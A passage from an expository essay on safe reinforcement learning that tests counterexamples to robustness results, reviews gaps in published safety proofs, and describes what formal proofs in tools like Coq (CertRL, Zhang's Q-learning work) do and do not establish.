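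4. Does the failure survive small changes of the numbers? One exact number is enough to refute a theorem about all MDPs, but a failure that disappears when a probability changes slightly is easy to exclude with an extra condition. In the two-state MDP, the reversal survives. If the inferior actions are worth 0.20 and 0.10 instead of 0.11 and 0.10, reversed values still score better than the true ones.

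Another of Korkmaz's examples is weaker. Two actions are worth 0.01 and 0 in one state, and 0.8 and 1 in another state at a distance of 1. Values change linearly in between, so the best action switches at a distance of 0.048 from the first state, which is too close for robustness at ε = 0.1. Korkmaz restores robustness by raising the values in the first state to 0.8 and 0.7, which overestimates the better action 80-fold. But lowering the other action's value from 0 to −0.02 also works, because it moves the switch to a distance of 0.13, so robustness here requires some error in the values but not an overestimate.

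5. What weaker claim remains? Nine unsafe runs out of 60 refute a limit of 5%, but they are compatible with a limit of 25%, and with 95% confidence the true rate is below that. Korkmaz's results count against using the values of inferior actions and leave the certificate for the best action standing. In the single-action MDP, the safety conclusion survived the failed assumption.

Asking the questions in this order saves work because, if the environment violates another assumption, the remaining questions do not matter for the theorem. The failure may still matter to an engineer whose system violates the same assumption.

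### What a machine-checked proof adds

Experiments cannot find every invalid step. The optimality claim for CVaR went unrefuted for years, and Goodall and Belardinelli's shield had a perfect score despite the gap in its proof. A proof assistant accepts a step only if it follows from definitions, stated assumptions and results it has already checked. It would have rejected Chow and colleagues' exchange of maximum and minimum, because no valid general rule permits it. It would also have rejected Nadjahi and colleagues' use of Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a proof that the computed value is an average of independent quantities. It would not have accepted that an ellipsoid with a radius of 3.82 in four dimensions contains 99.99% of a normal distribution.

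A proof assistant would not have rejected the assumption about uncertainty behind Soft-SPIBB. In a formal proof, an assumption is part of the statement ("if this holds, then the loss is at most that"), and the statement can be correct even if the assumption almost never holds. If the assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and the proof assistant accepts that too. Formalization helps a critic because the formal statement lists every assumption, so none can stay hidden in the argument.

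Existing formal proofs cover the foundations of reinforcement learning. *CertRL* (2020) presents a library of proofs for Coq, another proof assistant, with three main results. Value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation, converges to the optimal values. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, converges to an optimal policy. For an MDP that ends after n steps, applying the Bellman equation step by step gives the optimal value.

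The first two results are about discounted MDPs that never end and policies that always choose the same action in the same state. *On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control* (2022), a later account by one of the library's developers, lists it under model-based reinforcement learning. The algorithms work with the MDP's transition probabilities, so the proofs do not address errors from estimating them from data, which are the main concern of safe policy improvement.

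Zhang covers algorithms that do learn from data. The formal proofs for Q-learning and linear temporal difference learning allow the samples to come from one continuing run, in which each state depends on the one before, so the samples need not be independent. Both proofs use the Robbins–Siegmund theorem. Roughly, by this theorem, a nonnegative random quantity converges if it shrinks on average, apart from disturbances whose total is finite. Here the quantity measures how far the learner's estimates are from their target.

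The theorem establishes convergence with probability 1, but it doesn't bound the number of steps needed for accurate estimates. An algorithm whose estimates are useless for the first billion steps can still converge with probability 1. Without a convergence rate, an engineer cannot derive a number of samples or an error probability δ from the theorem. Zhang mentions convergence rates as a possible extension.

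Neither project proves a safety guarantee, and CertRL's restriction to fixed actions would make it harder to prove one. The best policy for the drone with a crash limit of 0.01 takes the short route one time in five. A policy that always chooses the same action at the depot has to take the long route to stay within the limit, and has a value of 9 instead of 9.1. A formal proof about constrained MDPs would therefore have to start from a definition of policy that includes random choices.
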